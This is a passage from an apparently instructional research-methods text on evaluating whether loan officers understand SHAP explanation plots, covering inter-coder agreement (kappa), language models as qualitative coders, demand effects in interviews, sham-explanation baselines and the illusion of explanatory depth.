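The two coders agree on 32 of the 40 answers, or 0.80, but they would agree on some even if they labelled the answers at random. Coder A labels 17 of the 40 answers "accurate" (0.425) and coder B labels 15 (0.375). If they labelled at random at these rates, both would choose "accurate" for 0.425 × 0.375 = 0.159 of the answers and "inaccurate" for 0.575 × 0.625 = 0.359. The chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.519.

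Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.519) ÷ (1 − 0.519) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

It is unclear whether 0.58 is good enough. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) reports that Landis and Koch themselves called their scale "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff, who developed a similar coefficient called alpha, asks for at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

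The eight disputed answers are more informative than the label. Perhaps coder A accepted "the average applicant" as a description of the 0.40 and coder B did not. The team can then specify in its coding instructions that this description isn't enough, and have the coders judge new answers. *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, an online lesson on qualitative analysis, explains that such a coefficient is meaningful only for material that the coders judged separately, before discussing it. If the team recalculated kappa for the same 40 answers after the coders discussed them, it would probably be close to 1, but only because of that discussion.

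Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose nearly all the officers answer well. The coders agree that 31 answers are accurate and 1 is inaccurate, and they again differ on 8, with 5 disagreements in one direction and 3 in the other. They still agree on 80% of the answers, but chance agreement is now 0.78 and kappa falls to 0.09.

The low value points to a real problem, although it can be confusing and people often treat it as a defect of kappa. Of the nine answers that at least one coder found fault with, the two coders agreed about only one. In a study of misunderstandings, these are the answers the team most needs to judge well. Readers can see this disagreement if a paper prints all four counts.

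### Whether to measure agreement at all

Many qualitative researchers think they shouldn't use a coefficient like kappa in their work. Braun and Clarke make this case for reflexive thematic analysis, in which the researcher has no fixed list of codes and develops the themes through the analysis. They call attempts to demonstrate reliable coding in this setting "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They hold that meaning depends on context, and they treat the researcher's perspective as a resource. A former loan officer and a psychologist would probably build different themes from the same interviews, and on this view neither would have made a mistake.

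Braun and Clarke accept measures of coder agreement in some kinds of thematic analysis. In the approaches they call "coding reliability" thematic analysis, several coders apply a codebook and use their agreement as a sign of quality. In another family of approaches, researchers use a structured codebook but don't usually measure agreement. Braun and Clarke object to reviewers who demand agreement statistics from everyone, and to authors who cite their work to support procedures that Braun and Clarke oppose. They would like each approach to meet its own standards.

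Without a second coder, a researcher may find whatever themes she likes, but calculating kappa would do little to prevent that. Two people trained to use the code "bar as a mark" may apply it to the same passages, but their agreement doesn't show that the idea explains anything. Looking for contrary cases is a better test. Whether an officer was right about the 0.40 doesn't depend on the researcher's perspective, so Braun and Clarke's argument gives no reason to leave such verdicts unchecked.

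McDonald and colleagues arrive at a similar division by looking at what researchers do. In a sample of papers from 2016 to 2018 at two large conferences on how people use computers, they found 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis. Only 32 of these reported a measure of agreement between coders, and six of the 32 gave a simple percentage, which does not correct for chance agreement. Of the 179 papers that used interviews, 16 reported a measure. A missing kappa is therefore not, by itself, a sign of careless work.

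They advise against measuring agreement when developing the codes is part of the analysis, when there is only one researcher, or when coding takes little interpretation. They consider it useful when several people have to code consistently, when coders apply an existing codebook, or when the team wants to report numbers. They also warn that researchers who aim for reliability may become less sensitive to complex ideas in the data.

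In their own paper, for example, two of them first decided which papers counted as qualitative, a judgment people could disagree about. They coded 70 papers separately, got a kappa of 0.85, and divided the rest between them. Later they noted whether each paper reported certain practices, such as using a coefficient. They didn't calculate agreement for this step because it took so little interpretation.

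By these criteria, the loan team should calculate kappa for its verdicts on answers, because it wants to publish completeness and correctness as numbers. It shouldn't calculate kappa for the theme about marks. One paper in the sample omits kappa because coders of semi-structured interviews may attach the same code to different sections of the transcript. The loan team can avoid this problem by having both coders judge the whole answer to a numbered question.

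A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right, since both may misread SHAP values as causes. Whoever checks the reference account for the team should also check a few of the scored answers.

### Language models as coders

Coding takes so long that many researchers have tried to give the job to a language model. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to scoring a loan interview, reported in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*. They used 72 transcripts of semi-structured interviews with mathematics teachers about fractions and proportion. Two experts separately scored each transcript on four mathematical ideas, giving 0 for no evidence that the teacher understood the idea, 1 for partial evidence and 2 for explicit evidence, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers used 12 transcripts to develop their instructions for GPT-4.1, a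 model from 2025, and compared its scores with the experts' on the other 60.

| Instructions to the model | Kappa, first version | Kappa, refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules and examples | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus reasoning in four steps | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus a majority vote over ten runs | 0.38 | 0.61 |

To refine the instructions, Tang and colleagues looked at disagreements, clarified the boundaries between neighbouring scores and changed the examples. The four reasoning steps were to find relevant passages, compare them with the definition, judge the strength of the evidence and choose a score. These steps helped only when the instructions were already clear. This suggests that a team should work on defining a "1" before it tries cleverer prompts, though they didn't test the differences for statistical significance.

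Even with the refined instructions and the four steps, the model gave the same four scores as the experts for only 28 of the 60 transcripts. It did worse on longer ones. With the refined rules and examples alone, the transcripts it scored entirely correctly averaged 108 tokens (words or parts of words), and those with at least one error averaged 200. An hour-long interview with a loan officer produces thousands of words, so scoring one answer at a time would be safer than giving the model the whole interview at once.

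The small trial during development overestimated how well the model codes. The refined instructions, with rules and examples, reached a kappa of 0.74 on five transcripts but only 0.49 on the 60 new ones. Five transcripts with four scores each make only 20 scores, so a couple of chance agreements can change kappa a lot. Tang and colleagues used this trial only to decide when the instructions were ready, not as evidence of the model's performance.

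Their results also include a real example of the problem with rare verdicts. For one of the four ideas, the model gave the same score as the experts in 93% of transcripts, yet kappa was only 0.20. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to uneven categories, was 0.97. A coefficient that only subtracts chance agreement can't be higher than the raw agreement, so the 0.97 probably includes partial credit for near misses, such as a 1 where the experts gave a 2.

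All these figures depend on the experts' scores being correct. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five language models used 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", to label 2,560 messages that teachers had written to an AI platform. To compare two coders, the researchers divided the number of codes both had given a message by the number that at least one had given. If one coder chose "Grading" and the other chose "Grading" and "Unit Planning", the overlap was 0.5. The average overlap was 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model.

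An outside expert showed no clear overall preference for the human coders, although the models look clearly worse on these figures alone. She compared pairs of codings for the same message without being told who had produced them. Where she had a preference between a person and a model, she chose the person 265 times and the model 250, a difference that could easily be chance. Her choices varied a good deal by model. She preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of the pairs where she had a preference, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37%.

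There was only one such expert, and another might have agreed with the human coders more often. The messages were also much shorter than interviews. Even so, low agreement with human coders doesn't prove that a model codes badly.

The errors differed by code. Models tended to overuse codes that depend on a teacher's unstated intention. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means offering support at different levels, the expert approved 86% of the disputed human uses and 27% of the models'. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, tended to underuse codes instead, leaving 41% of messages without any, compared with 2% for the human coders. The human coders agreed fairly well on when to use "Entire Lesson Planning", but the expert found their use too narrow and approved 56% of the models' disputed uses and 32% of theirs. Many of these percentages are based on fewer than 20 pairs, so they show the direction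 of an error more reliably than its size.

Consistency was a poor guide to whether a model was right. When the researchers ran four of the models a second time, each gave mostly the same codes as before, with kappas between 0.87 and 0.995. When all five models gave a message the same code, it matched the human coders' code only 63% of the time, so rerunning a model or comparing several won't reveal the mistakes they share.

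Tests from 2025 also had mixed results, according to the review in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Dunivin found a kappa of at least 0.60 for eight of nine codes in a socio-historical study with GPT-4. Ashwin and colleagues found that models could overuse certain categories by a factor of more than five. In other work from that year, models did best with clear, concrete codes. An example is "says that the bars add up to the score", which takes less interpretation than "reads the bars as marks".

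None of these studies scored explanations of a SHAP plot. A model might score vague answers about SHAP too high, because its training data probably includes many correct explanations and it could interpret an officer's answer as one of them. If she says "it starts from the average", the model may credit her with statement 1 even though she meant the average applicant. The team can make such errors easier to catch by requiring the model to quote the officer for every statement it credits.

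For eight officers, a model would save little time, because questions 1 to 11 produce only 88 answers, which two people can score in a day or two. A model could be useful for the comparison of two groups of 36 officers, which would produce 792 answers in the second interview alone. Two people could first score 100 of these answers separately, then compare their scores with each other's and with the model's. If most of the model's errors are on one statement, they can score that statement themselves, use the model for the others, and spot-check the longest answers.

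## Demand effects: answers shaped by the interviewer and the setting

A demand effect is a change in answers caused by cues about what the researcher hopes or expects to hear. For example, an officer might call a plot "really helpful" because the interviewer seemed proud of it and she wanted to be nice. Two coders can agree that she said this without knowing whether she meant it. The effect happens during the interview, so no scoring method can remove it from the transcript later.

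### How participants work out what a study is for

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that participants treat a study as a problem to solve. They try to work out what the researcher wants to show and then, largely without being aware of it, behave in ways that support it. He was thinking mainly of college students, who tend to share the researcher's hope that the work will be useful and who often asked him afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment.

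In informal trials with three or four people per group, Orne's laboratory looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Each person got about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up in pairs, with 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they still carried on for several hours. When asked, they said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar. A loan officer who can't see the point of a SHAP plot may likewise assume that it has one and come up with one herself.

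Participants can pick up cues from rumours, the invitation, the interviewer, the room and the procedure. Orne's example is a test that people take twice with a treatment in between, from which everybody can infer that the researcher expects a change. The loan study has this problem because officers answer questions before they see the plots, after they have used them, and again two weeks later. An officer who says "I understand it much better now" may be reporting a change because the schedule led her to expect one.

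*Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* distinguishes the cues from their effect on the results. According to Orne, every study contains such cues, but they don't always push answers towards the hypothesis. He suspected that they have the most influence when they convey the study's purpose without making it obvious. If the purpose is too obvious, participants may try especially hard to be honest. An interviewer who said she had spent two years on the plot and hoped everyone would love it might get harsher answers than one who only smiled at each compliment.

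### Other reasons for a flattering answer

An officer may also praise the plot, or claim to understand it, for reasons that have nothing to do with the study's purpose.

| Reason | What the officer might say | How the team could recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect: she thinks the team hopes the plot will help | "I'd never have noticed her debts without it." | Officers who believe the study has another purpose answer differently |
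| Politeness: she doesn't want to hurt anyone's feelings | "It's very nicely done." | She is more critical in an anonymous note |
| Wish to look competent: she doesn't want to seem slow | "Yes, the base value, obviously." | She can't explain the base value when the interviewer asks |
| Habit of agreeing: she says yes to most statements | "Yes" to "The plot is easy to read." | She also says yes to "The plot is hard to read" |

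These reasons can bias answers in opposite directions. An officer who wants the study to succeed may play down what she already knew, which makes the plot seem more informative than it was. One who wants to look competent may say the plot told her nothing new, even if it did. At a bank, officers may also suspect that management wants to know who follows the score, and praise the plot to protect themselves.

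### Two identical phones in Bangalore

The best-known measurement of a demand effect in research on how people use technology comes from Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*. In Bangalore, India, they interviewed 250 male drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and 200 male students at an elite scientific institute, for two to three minutes each.

In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other in random order. She introduced herself as a computer scientist trying to improve video players, and pointed out the phone that "uses my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same, and why. One interviewer was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month, and the other had grown up in the neighbourhood. The foreign interviewer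 needed a translator with the drivers, so the local interviewer translated.

| Participants | Interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's video | Preferred the other video | Said they looked the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | | 103 | 41 | 56 |

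The videos were identical, so people with a preference should have split about evenly. Instead, 103 preferred the interviewer's and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5. When the foreign interviewer questioned drivers through a translator, the ratio was 5. But only seven of those drivers chose the other phone, and if two more had chosen it, the ratio would have been 3.7. The difference between the two interviewers wasn't statistically significant among the drivers in this experiment.

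In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one of the videos visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels and halving its frame rate. Some participants heard no claim about either phone, while others heard that the worse video was running on the interviewer's new player.

| Participants | Who claimed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Said they looked the same |
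|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

More drivers preferred the foreign interviewer's video to the better one, but the gap of 27 to 19 could be due to chance. The rise from 4 to 27 is much too large to be explained that way. The difference between the foreign and the local interviewer was only just significant this time (p = 0.049). The study can't show whether that difference came from the foreigner's higher status, the translator or both.

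Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants seemed to believe what they said. One student who had watched two identical videos told the interviewer, "You are having a better frame rate," and others gave equally detailed reasons. A loan officer may likewise give a precise reason for an opinion that the interviewer has influenced.

The study measured which video people preferred, so its ratios don't show that officers are 2.5 times as likely to understand a plot, or to claim that they do, if the interviewer made it. People can pick up a preference from a cue like "my new player", but they can't learn from it what the 0.40 means. The closest parallel in the loan interview is an opinion question such as "Which of these two plots do you find clearer?" Even there, the effect could be smaller or reversed, since all the participants in the study were men, both interviewers were women, and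 outsiders don't have high status everywhere. Dell and colleagues mention research in rural Kenya, where people may treat outsiders with suspicion.

### Trust in the people running the workshop

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people without a machine-learning background look inside language models. Before designing it, the researchers held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students. The students learned to use logit lens, a technique that shows which words are closest to a model's internal state after each layer. They worked through a tutorial that required some programming, then explored a question of their own. The researchers collected surveys and field notes but did not interview anyone.

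When the researchers asked students for their views of such techniques, several either offered no opinion or said they trusted logit lens because of their contact with the facilitators, not because of what the technique had shown them. These answers are useful because a survey that asked only "Do you trust logit lens?" would have recorded the same trust without its source. But every student had met the facilitators, so the workshop can't show how much the facilitators influenced the answers. It also doesn't show how many students trusted the technique because of the people who taught it.

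Most of the students said they now understood more about how language models produce text. Some became more confident in explaining the process, while others, who had been the most confident beforehand, became less confident. One wrote, "I am now more aware of how confused I am." Lincroft and colleagues think these students had corrected an inflated view of their knowledge, since they were also making competent observations.

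That is plausible, and a wish to please the facilitators would hardly make someone report more confusion after their lesson. But there are other possible explanations. People who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up, so some would probably have given lower ratings the second time anyway. Admitting confusion may also make a good impression among philosophers.

### How large demand effects usually are

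*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. The cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If officers' ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift of that size would be about 0.3 points.

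Effects vary widely around the average. The paper's prediction interval, the range in which most effects in new settings should fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. Cues could therefore make a plot look better or worse than it is, so a team can't correct for them by subtracting 0.3 points from everyone's rating.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) randomly told some of their 2,254 participants the study's hypothesis. The participants shared out money, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

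This result is compatible with the meta-analysis, because a small average effect with such a wide spread allows for some studies that find no effect. It is reassuring for anonymous online questionnaires, but in an interview somebody sits across the table and reacts to each answer. Both papers also deal with explicit cues. If Orne was right that the strongest cues are clear but unobtrusive, studies that tell people the hypothesis may understate the effect of an approving smile.

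*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, an overview of methods from experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough and that researchers can put bounds on the effect if doubts remain. For the loan study, this could mean telling half of the officers "We hope you'll find the plot useful" and the other half "We suspect the plot isn't much use". If the ratings hardly differ, demand is unlikely to explain them, but the comparison would need far more than eight officers.

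### An interviewer who didn't build the plot

The simplest precaution is to have someone who didn't build the tool ask the questions. In the Bangalore study, the drivers' answers changed a lot when the interviewer claimed the worse video as hers. When nobody claimed it, most of the drivers recognized the better one. In the GAM Changer study, the tool's developers also evaluated it. Participants gave it a perfect average of 7.00 for enjoyment, which may be sincere, but there is no way to tell how much of it was courtesy.

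An independent interviewer has to tell officers that she is independent, because otherwise they will probably assume that she made the plot or works for whoever did. She also needs to know SHAP well enough to notice when "income was worth a quarter" needs a follow-up, which rules out many people with no stake in the tool. After the PatchLens workshop, it seems wise for somebody other than the interviewer to hand out the leaflet and answer questions about it, so that officers don't have to judge a plot in front of the person who explained it to them.

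It can help if the interviewer resembles the participants. Dell and colleagues cite a study in which Indian graduate students in the United States gave more feedback on a website to an Indian interviewer than to an American one, though the study had only 16 participants. A former loan officer might be a good interviewer for the bank, but a current supervisor would be a bad choice because officers would have even more reason to hide their confusion.

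### A language model as the interviewer

A team could also have a language model ask the questions in a text chat. Officers might then admit to more confusion, since nobody is in the room to disappoint or impress. But they might assume that the bank reads the chat, or that the same people made the plot and the chatbot.

Many of Orne's cues would also remain, including the invitation, the leaflet and the repeated questions. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) warns that researchers often don't control for demand in studies involving computers, partly because they think computerized procedures are immune to some of the experimenter's influence. The online experiments by Woodley and colleagues had no interviewer in the room and showed no demand effect, but their participants weren't talking to an AI about their work.

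The quality of the follow-ups matters at least as much. A model that answers "Great point!" signals approval as much as a nod does, and one that offers two interpretations of "a quarter" is asking a leading question. A team should therefore test the guide with both human and model interviewers, assigning officers at random. Somebody who sees only the written follow-ups, without knowing who asked them, can judge whether they were neutral and whether any ambiguous remark went unexplored. Ten interviews of each kind would provide plenty of follow-ups to compare, but would probably be too few to show whether officers admit more to the model.

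### Two displays without labels

If the team wants to know whether officers prefer its plot to another display, such as a short written list of reasons, it can label the two displays "A" and "B" and vary the order. The interviewer shouldn't know which one the team made. Both should look equally finished, because participants can easily guess that the polished one is new and the plain one is there for comparison.

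Demand effects can mislead even a small study. Suppose the two displays are equally good and each of eight officers picks one. By chance, seven or more would pick the team's own display in about 3.5% of such studies. If the officers favoured that display as strongly as the men in Bangalore, on average, favoured the interviewer's video, the figure would rise to about 28%. The team might then report a clear preference that it had created itself.

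Removing the labels mainly helps with questions about preference. An officer can choose display A without prompting and still believe that its bars show what causes people to repay loans.

### An empty explanation as a comparison

Participants may like an explanation simply because they got one. Researchers can test for this by giving one group a sham explanation, which sounds like a reason but contains no information. The idea comes from an experiment in which an experimenter asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies".

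Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother, who wants to lose weight and doesn't care for salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw what the app calculated and with what certainty, and ten read sham explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

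| Out of ten people | No explanation | Sham explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The middle column shows that people can feel they understand even when an explanation has no content. Without that column, the other two would suggest that the explanations improved people's understanding. The groups were very small, everyone had a background in IT, and little was at stake, so the exact numbers mean little. But Eiband and colleagues are right to recommend a sham explanation as a baseline.

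Sham explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants judged whether Eurovision Song Contest songs were winners or losers. Fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, report that people in an image classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *The illusion of control* (2018), however, reports that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings they could change, whether or not the settings worked. Since a sham can make people's responses more or less favorable, a team has to test its own sham to measure the effect.

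For the loan study, the sham could be a sentence such as "The model gave this applicant 0.60 because it took her income, debts and years in the job into account." If officers given this sentence are as satisfied as those given the plot, satisfaction with the plot isn't evidence that the bars helped. The comparison can't separate demand effects from the comfort of being given a reason, which officers might also feel at work with no researcher present. The team would also have to use invented applicants and tell officers afterwards that the explanation was uninformative.

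### Questions with checkable answers

Dell and colleagues advise researchers to ask for facts where possible rather than rely mainly on opinions. An officer who wants to please the interviewer can easily praise the plot, but wanting to please won't help her work out the covered score of 0.30. Of the remedies here, questions with checkable answers best protect a study of understanding.

Performance measures don't remove demand effects entirely. According to *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, researchers tend to see demand as a problem for subjective measures, so they often leave it uncontrolled when they measure performance. But officers who think the plot is important may try harder in a study than they would on an ordinary working day.

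Demand effects can also produce wrong answers. When the interviewer asks about the applicant who pays off all her debts, the correct reply is that the plot doesn't show her new score. An officer who thinks the team wants the plot to look useful has a reason to offer a number instead. An officer who thinks the study is about people who trust plots too much has a reason to say "I can't tell" to everything, particularly if the interviewer has called that a good answer. The interview guide should therefore include both questions that officers can answer from the plot and questions that they can't.

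### Asking what the study wanted

Orne recommended asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about. He suggested starting with an open question and encouraging anyone who says "I don't know" to guess. He warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants don't volunteer what they know because they suspect it would spoil their data, and researchers don't probe further because they don't want to lose that data. He also preferred an interviewer who didn't know how the participant had behaved during the study.

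In the loan study, this question belongs at the end of the second interview, because officers who hear it at the first would have two weeks to think about what the team wants. An officer's guess about the purpose does not prove that the guess influenced her answers. She may have inferred the purpose from those answers, and Woodley and colleagues' participants knew the hypothesis without acting on it. But if all the officers who praised the plot thought the team wanted praise, and the critical ones didn't, the praise is hard to interpret.

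Orne also described a check that a team can run before the study. The team shows the materials to a few officers who won't take part, describes what participants will do, and asks what they think the team hopes to find. The officers then answer the opinion questions as if they had used the plot. Orne called this an approximation, not proof. But if these officers give the same compliments as people who have used the plot, the compliments are weak evidence that the plot is good.

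## Errors in people's reports of their own understanding

A loan officer who says "I understand this plot" may be wrong, even if the interviewer is neutral and she has no wish to flatter anyone. She can only report how well she thinks she understands the plot, and people often misjudge that. They also misjudge what led them to a decision. Some people understand a display better than they can explain it, so their answers make them look more confused than they are.

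### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people would say they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for this tendency to overestimate how well we understand a mechanism. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original experiments. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work, answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

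People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. The ratings fell more for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films, so general overconfidence can't be the whole reason. Other researchers later calculated an effect size of 0.49 standard deviations from two of the experiments. The drop has also replicated well on other topics. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports that people's ratings fell after they tried to explain a government policy, in a much larger sample than earlier studies had used.

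The illusion of understanding probably has several causes, most of which apply to a SHAP plot. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they see. An officer who can name the income bar and the debts bar may feel that she knows how the model arrives at them. She also has no clear sign that her understanding is complete, as she would when naming the capital of Peru. Most people also rarely have to explain how anything works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, that people believe they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

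Training in a subject doesn't necessarily help people judge how well they understand it. According to *The Curse of Expertise*, people with more education judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately but overrated it in the field they had studied. A data scientist at the bank might therefore overrate her grasp of the plot at least as much as a loan officer would.

### The same effect with SHAP values

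In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who used SHAP values to judge loan requests. The participants played private lenders on an invented platform, where a model predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 requests, with red cells for values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells for values that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed its exact SHAP value. Participants could also load other requests and try out invented borrowers.

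Forty people from a university mailing list took part in a video call with a moderator. Another 107 people, all with degrees, took part online without a moderator and spent up to five minutes with the predictions alone before seeing any SHAP values. Both groups then explored the SHAP values for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model behaves, took an eight-question test and saw their test results. They rated their understanding after each stage. On the scale, 1 meant knowing which features the model uses and what it predicts, 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others, and 7 meant also knowing how much each value counts and how features interact.

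| Average rating (1 to 7) | With moderator (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing the explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the moderated group, writing the explanation lowered the average rating by 0.65 points. That is about 0.57 standard deviations, close to the figure for the original experiments. Online, the rating fell by only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. Chromik and colleagues suspect that the online participants thought less carefully. Those participants spent an average of 6.7 minutes on the explanation, compared with 10.9 in the moderated group. The groups also differed in age and background, so the moderator may not be the reason for the difference. Still, someone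 who writes only one vague sentence is unlikely to discover what they don't know, and an interviewer can ask them to say more.

Online, people's ratings of their own understanding dropped most when they saw their test results. This is weaker evidence of an illusion, because anyone who learns they got three of eight questions right will probably lower their rating. The test was hard, and participants averaged 2.85 correct answers with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.86 expected from guessing.

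Taking the test barely changed the ratings when participants didn't know their results, though ratings rose slightly in the moderated group. People evidently don't notice that their predictions are wrong unless somebody tells them, so an officer who has just answered questions 3 to 11 without feedback may feel as confident as before.

The test asked what the whole model would do, but participants had only seen explanations of individual cases, so someone could know exactly what a SHAP value means and still do badly. All six moderated participants who thought aloud realized that features interact, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some remembered a striking combination, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and overlooked another feature that had contributed. The results therefore show that people overrate how much they learn about a model from single cases,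 but not how many people misread the cells themselves.

### Turning the illusion into a measurement

The loan team can use the same sequence, in which the officer rates her understanding, explains the plot and rates her understanding again. The first rating comes immediately before question 1 and the second straight after the teach-back. If the interviewer asked for the first rating at the end of the task, the discussion of the screenshots would fall between the two ratings, and the team couldn't tell whether that discussion or the explanation had changed the officer's mind. The invented results below also include how many of the six statements in the reference account each officer had expressed correctly by the end of question 11.

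| Officer | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining | Drop | Statements expressed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 5.25 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 3 |

The average drop of 1.25 points suggests that these officers had overrated their understanding, but the officers differed widely. Officer A discovered that she knew less than she thought. Officer B knows the least, but her rating didn't change. She may have given a short explanation that sounded fine to her. Officer C knows the most and lost the most confidence, perhaps because explaining the plot made her think about what she couldn't tell from it. If the team used the drop to measure ignorance, they would rate C as the most ignorant and mistake B for well informed.

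The two scales also have different units, so the team can't subtract three statements from a rating of 5. The team can make a better comparison by asking, just before question 3, "I have nine more questions about the plot. How many do you think you'll get right?" An officer who says eight and gets five right has overestimated her score by three.

Researchers disagree about what the drop means. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argue that people may be judging a different kind of knowledge before and after they explain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* similarly argues that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use this?". Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker doesn't want to hear about radio waves. An officer who rates her understanding at 6 may mean that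 she can find the longest bar, and she may be right. If she lowers her rating to 4 after having to explain what the bar stands for, she may have realized that the interviewer meant something else, rather than that she had overestimated her understanding.

The team can reduce this problem by asking a more precise question both times, such as "How well could you explain to a colleague what each number on this plot means?" It should also define a few points on the scale, as Chromik and colleagues did. The definitions mustn't reveal anything about how to interpret the plot, so 7 could mean "I could answer any question my colleague asks about the plot", but not "I know that the bars don't show causes".

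Explaining something may also make people doubt themselves in general. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis with six preregistered experiments, examines whether explaining one thing, such as a zip, lowers people's ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. To check for this, the interviewer can have officers also rate a topic they are not asked to explain, such as how banks set mortgage rates, at the same two moments. If ratings fall by 1.25 points for the plot and 0.75 for mortgages, about half a point of the drop is specific to the plot.

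It is less clear whether people overrate their understanding more on topics they feel they ought to know. This would matter at a bank, where officers may feel they ought to understand credit scores. Gaviria and Corredor found this effect in earlier work, but they found no direct effect in a 2024 experiment with 255 students.

A small team should treat its average drop in ratings with caution. If the true drop is 0.49 standard deviations and each officer's two ratings correlate at 0.5, the team needs about 35 officers for an 80% chance of detecting it.

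### Why did you approve this one?

An officer can also be wrong about what led her to a decision. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people often come up with a plausible one and sincerely believe it.

In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

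Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such reports are sometimes right. Somebody who says she bought an umbrella because of the rain is probably right. But an onlooker could have given the same reason, so her report doesn't show that she observed her own thinking. They also accepted that people know a lot about the contents of their minds, such as what they feel or are paying attention to.

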